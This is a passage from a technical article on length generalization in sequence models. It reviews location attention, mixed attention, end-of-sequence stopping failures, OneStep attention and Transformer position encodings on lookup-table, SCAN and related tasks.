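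The next example is an input of eleven symbols (a bit string, nine tables and a full stop). Dubois and colleagues tested nothing longer in the basic version of the task. The distance between neighbours is now 0.1, and the minimum width is 0.27/11, or about 0.025. The same three settings move the focus from 0 to 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, one symbol per output. Each neighbour gets about 0.00025 of the peak weight, which is more than before but still negligible. Even on extremely long inputs, this share would rise only to about 0.001.

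One number in the calculation does leave its training range. The basic version's training inputs had three to six symbols, so the distance between neighbours was never below 0.2, and now it is 0.1. This is harmless because the number is used only in a fixed sum, not as an input to any learned layer.

The gates do come from learned layers, and they are a weaker point. The small network inside the module may not produce the same settings at the tenth output step as at the third. A sigmoid also never quite reaches 1. Suppose the gate on the previous position is 0.99. With eleven symbols, the focus lands at most 0.01 short of its target. The target still gets nearly all the weight, so the next step starts from almost the right place. With 101 symbols, a full step is only 0.01. The shortfall grows as the focus moves along until it cancels most of the step, and the focus gets stuck about three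 quarters of the way through the input. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea found location attention brittle in practice, and they suspect that soft gates like these let errors build up as inputs get longer.

### Adding content attention back

The location attender meets the requirement for patterns of position but ignores what the symbols are. The full model, the mix attender, therefore blends it with content attention:

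$$\alpha_{ij} = m_i\,\lambda_{ij} + (1 - m_i)\,\gamma_{ij}$$

where $\gamma_{ij}$ are the content attention weights and $\lambda_{ij}$ the location weights. The mixing weight $m_i$ is another sigmoid, which the model computes from the decoder's state at each output step. When it is near 1 the model attends by location, and when it is near 0 it attends by content. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so the blend does too.

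Content attention is needed when the right position depends on a symbol that can appear anywhere. Dubois and colleagues built a version of the lookup-table task in which the bit string is followed by up to ten irrelevant table names, an exclamation mark, and then the real tables. The position of the first real table therefore varies, and the model has to find the exclamation mark by its content. It can then move along the input one symbol at a time.

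Dubois and colleagues show one such case in detail, from a test set with inputs longer than those in training. The mix attender used location attention for the bit string, then switched almost entirely to content attention and found the first real table. It then went back to location attention, with the gate on the previous position at 1 and a step count of 1, the same rule as in the worked example. The width stayed at its minimum throughout. The mixing weight never reached exactly 0 or 1, which they see as an advantage because the model can then easily learn to switch between the two kinds of attention. One step of content attention should have been enough to find the table, but the model consistently used three.

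## How location attention did on longer inputs

In principle, the location attender can follow one rule at any length, such as moving one symbol further along at each output, but it has to learn that rule in training. Dubois and colleagues tested whether it does on three versions of the lookup-table task, each with six tables and about 10,000 training problems of one to four tables. They held back 3,000 problems of two to four tables to test familiar lengths, and built five more test sets of 5,000 problems each, with chains of five to nine tables.

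They kept the same small recurrent encoder-decoder model and changed only its attention module. Three baseline modules used content attention, each with a different scoring formula. Two others used the formulas from the Transformer and its variant Transformer-XL, which also encode position.

### Forward, reversed and noisy chains

In the earlier example, t1 maps 000 to 110. Suppose it also maps 110 to 011, and t2 maps 011 to 001. Starting with 000 and applying t1 twice, then t2, gives "000 110 011 001", followed by the end-of-sequence token. The table shows how each version presents this problem and which input position, counting from 0, the model should attend to for each of the five outputs.

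| Version | Input | Correct attention |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 000 t1 t1 t2 . | 0 1 2 3 4 |
| Reversed | t2 t1 t1 000 . | 3 2 1 0 4 |
| Noisy start | 000 t6 t3 ! t1 t1 t2 . | 0 4 5 6 7 |

In the reversed version, the model has to start near the end, work backwards, and then jump to the full stop. In the noisy version, it has to find the table after the exclamation mark.

For the noisy version, Dubois and colleagues list the exclamation mark (position 3) as an extra target. This gives six targets for five outputs, which looks like a mistake. If they calculated attention errors from that list, even a model with perfect attention would have a nonzero error.

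### Accuracy and attention errors

At training lengths, the location attender, the mix attender and the best baseline (the Transformer formula) all reached 100% sequence accuracy. On longer forward chains, the baseline's accuracy fell to 0% with three extra tables, while the location attender's declined far more slowly.

The other two versions were much harder. The mix attender beat every baseline on both, but its accuracy was at most 40% with one extra table and 5% with two.

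The researchers also measured how far each model's attention was from the correct pattern. Averaged over the three versions, the mix attender's error rose from 2.1 at training lengths to 6.7 with five extra tables. The Transformer baseline's error rose from 2.8 to 13.9, while Transformer-XL's was somewhat lower at the longest length, at 11.4. These figures appear to be squared distances in input positions. If so, the mix attender was typically off by about 1.4 positions at training lengths and 2.6 at the longest, compared with 1.7 and 3.7 for the Transformer baseline. Part of the increase is unavoidable because longer inputs allow larger errors.

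A model can have 100% accuracy even when its attention is off by more than one position. Each encoder state also contains traces of earlier symbols, so the decoder can sometimes get the information it needs from a later position.

### The stopping problem

An output that ends too early counts as wrong under sequence accuracy, so as a second measure Dubois and colleagues scored only the symbols before the model's end-of-sequence token. If the correct output is "000 110 110 110 110 100" and the model stops after the fifth symbol, its sequence accuracy is 0, but it passes on the second measure because all five symbols are correct.

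By that measure, the location attender was always right on the forward task, even with nine tables. Its failures all came from stopping at the wrong point, usually too soon. When the researchers ignored stopping, the mix attender also did well on the noisy version but improved only a little on the reversed one, so stopping was not its only problem there.

The second measure is lenient, however, because it doesn't test whether a model that stops after five symbols could have produced the sixth. The attention errors have the same limitation, since they cover only the steps before the model stops.

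Dubois and colleagues suggest that the decoder counts its outputs and becomes more likely to stop once it passes the lengths it saw in training. No training output had more than five bit strings, so a limit of five would never have caused an error in training. The full stop in the input is a better cue because it marks the end at any length, but the training data gives the model no reason to prefer it. The model often produced a couple of extra steps before stopping, so the limit was not strict.

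They inferred this counter from the outputs rather than finding it in the network. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (Dräger, 2026) provides more direct evidence that recurrent networks can keep such a count. Dräger trained small networks to copy eight symbols two, three or four times and then stop, and found that the hidden state kept track of how many symbols remained. When Dräger altered it to match a state with one copy fewer to go, the network stopped one copy early and got the whole shortened output right in 94.4% of new sequences. This shows that such a count can control stopping, but it doesn't show that one caused the failures on lookup tables, because these networks had no attention and were not tested on longer outputs.

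### How much the comparison can support

The Transformer baselines were attention formulas inside a recurrent network. A full Transformer has no recurrence and stacks many layers of attention, so the drop from 100% to 0% doesn't show how one would perform. Dubois and colleagues left testing full Transformers for later work.

The tasks were also artificial, and they suited the new module, whose building blocks are nearly a description of how to solve the forward and reversed versions. This objection is strongest for the forward task, because the model mostly failed on the reversed task even though it had the right building blocks. Being able to represent a rule therefore didn't guarantee that the model would learn it.

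Dubois and colleagues defend the task by arguing that its known attention pattern helps identify what prevents a model from handling longer inputs. That is a good reason to use it as a diagnostic test, but success on it doesn't show that a method is useful elsewhere. They planned to try real data only after solving the stopping problem.

### Training without an end-of-sequence token

Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, trained models without the end-of-sequence token. At test time they let the models write past the correct length and cut the output at the best point. They did the same with models trained with the token, blocking it so that the models could not stop early.

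One task was to correctly close nested brackets of two kinds in sequences about ten times longer than those in training. Models trained with the token scored 0.60 to 0.68, depending on the nesting depth, and models trained without it scored 0.86 to 0.98.

On the length test of SCAN, the command-to-action task, an ordinary recurrent model got 16% of the long commands right. Blocking the end-of-sequence token raised this only to 18%, whereas a model trained without the token reached 61%. Learning when to stop had apparently made the model worse at writing the later actions, as well as making it stop early. This makes the leniency of Dubois's second measure more worrying. In small Transformers, by contrast, blocking the token worked nearly as well as training without it, raising accuracy from 0% to 53%, compared with 58%.

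Newman and colleagues also found that, in the bracket task, the hidden states of models trained with the end-of-sequence token shifted steadily with position in the sequence. On long inputs, the states moved beyond the region they had occupied in training. On SCAN, the hidden state got stuck once the token became the most probable output. When prevented from producing the token, the model tended to repeat its last action or write unrelated ones.

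The benefit was unclear in German-to-English translation. On sentences longer than those in training, the models without the token scored from 0.2 BLEU points lower to 1.3 points higher than those with it. Newman and colleagues suggest that ordinary sentences contain other clues to length.

A model trained this way also can't be used alone, because it needs a separate method to determine when to stop. For brackets, a simple classifier applied to the hidden state predicted with 92 to 100% accuracy where a long sequence could end. The researchers found no equally simple solution for SCAN or translation. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), on image captioning, describes earlier findings that models trained on long captions can also stop too late, continuing to write after they have covered everything relevant.

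### Simpler versions of location attention

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea returned to the lookup tables in 2023 and got much better results without removing the token. They counted an output as correct only if all of it was right, including the ending. The table gives the median accuracy of five runs, in percent, on chains of five, seven and nine lookup tables.

| Attention | Forward (5 / 7 / 9 tables) | Reversed (5 / 7 / 9 tables) |
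|---|---|---|
| Content | 33.3 / 0 / 0 | 3.7 / 0 / 0 |
| Relative | 100 / 100 / 100 | 78.2 / 0.8 / 0.4 |
| Location | 100 / 9.4 / 0 | 13.3 / 0 / 0 |
| Bidirectional relative | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| OneStep | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Monotonic | 100 / 98 / 29.9 | 28.5 / 0 / 0 |

Relative attention scores each input position partly by its distance from the current output step. On forward chains the right distance never changes, so the rule is easy to carry over to longer inputs, but on reversed chains it changes at every step. The bidirectional version solves this by letting the model choose between the encoder's states in their original order and in reverse. Reversing the states turns a backward task into a forward one, so the right distance stays constant.

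Plain relative attention scored 100%, yet Dubois and colleagues' Transformer-XL baseline, which used almost the same formula, was not their best baseline. Some of the failure they attributed to common attention mechanisms must therefore have come from other details of the network or its training. One possible reason for the difference is that Ray Chowdhury and Caragea included chains of five tables in their development set, which researchers normally use to choose between versions of a model. That gave them some information about longer inputs, though it hardly accounts for perfect scores at nine tables.

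They also report that stopping was generally not a problem when the attention mechanism suited the task. This is good evidence that training with an end-of-sequence token doesn't always produce a harmful output counter. It doesn't fully explain why Dubois's model wrote the right symbols but still stopped early.

OneStep is a simplified form of location attention. It starts from the previously attended position and moves forward by between zero and one symbol, in either the original or the reversed order. Much of the improvement came from removing flexibility. When Ray Chowdhury and Caragea restored the soft staircase, accuracy on forward chains of five tables fell from 100% to 41.9%. Using no activation function in its place gave 100%. Restoring the gates that choose a starting point barely changed accuracy at five tables but reduced it to 2.3% at seven.

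In a harder task, the model copies digits, writing each one once, three times or five times, depending on its value. "4 7" becomes "4 4 4 7 7 7 7 7", so the output step alone no longer determines the position to attend to. After training on inputs of 5 to 10 digits, OneStep scored 100% on inputs of 100 digits, while ordinary location attention scored 79.6% at 15 digits and 0% at 30. But OneStep failed when the task was to remove the repetitions, because its simpler rule can't jump over several symbols at once. Monotonic attention, which allows larger forward steps, scored 98.8% at the longest length in that task but, as the table shows, did badly on lookup tables.

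The gains were smaller on less artificial data. On the SCAN length test, OneStep mixed with content attention averaged 29.5%, compared with 20.7% for mixed location attention and 17.6% for content attention alone. On long questions from CFQ, a data set about films and people, content attention alone did best with 62.1%, and mixed location attention did worst with 44.8%.

### Length generalization in Transformers

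Transformers process their input in parallel and usually need a position encoding to represent symbol order. Absolute encodings give each position its own code, while relative encodings, including the widely used rotary encoding (RoPE), make attention depend on the distance between two symbols. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) found that a rule for choosing positions transfers to longer inputs with rotary encodings but is limited to the range seen in training with absolute encodings. Even with rotary encodings, accuracy declined as the attention became diluted.

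A relative encoding has trouble when the right distance grows with the input. Han, Chai and Wang (2026) proved this in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* for a single attention head that uses only position. Such a head can learn to attend to the previous symbol at any length, if the encoding can express that distance, but it can't learn to copy or reverse sequences of arbitrary length. The proof does not cover heads that also use content, or models with several layers. Forward lookup was easier for Ray Chowdhury and Caragea because their model numbered inputs and outputs separately. In a typical language model, input and output form one sequence, so the distance from each output back to its table grows with the chain.

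Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* that, under some further assumptions, an idealized form of attention generalizes to longer inputs if each output depends on a small, fixed number of earlier symbols that lie close together. In the lookup table task, each output after the first depends on only two earlier symbols, the previous output and one table, but these do not lie close together.

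Position coupling gives the same position number to symbols that belong together, so that they can be far apart in the sequence. When the task is to reverse "a b c", for instance, the input symbols get the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the output symbols get 3, 2 and 1. Golowich and colleagues extended this by training the model to predict the numbers itself. On problems that required following chains of two to five variable assignments, their models generalized well to inputs three times as long as those in training. The models did much worse without the coupling or without writing out the intermediate steps. The method resembles attentive guidance because the training data again contains information about which symbols belong together.

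Better position encodings alone have not solved the problem. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small Transformers with nine position encodings and three model sizes, then tested them on inputs up to eight times longer. No encoding worked on every task. One task was to find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and read what followed it, and 5 of the 27 combinations of encoding and size generalized to the longest inputs. When a task required chaining two such lookups, the models failed even at most training lengths, although they could not write down the intermediate result in this task.

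Leaving out the position encoding sometimes helps. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, kept the total length fixed, so every position was familiar from training, and changed only how far back a model had to look to copy ten symbols. The failures must therefore have come from the unfamiliar distances. Models trained on delays of 15 to 25 symbols handled other delays best with no position encoding and worst with RoPE. A model with no position encoding can still infer some order, because it processes each symbol without access to later ones.

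Recurrent networks still have an advantage on some tasks. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) found in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* that when keeping a running total, Transformers tend to learn a separate solution for each length, while recurrent networks reuse one solution. But the recurrent networks also failed on longer inputs when they had to read the whole sequence before writing the intermediate totals. The lookup table task has the same format, so recurrent models need attention to go back to the input.

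Large language models can get around some of these limits by writing out intermediate steps. At the largest task size, the five models that Altabaa and colleagues tested without reasoning were reliable on only the simplest tasks, such as checking whether an item was in a list. GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, solved most of the tasks at that size when it could reason first, but binary addition was among the exceptions.
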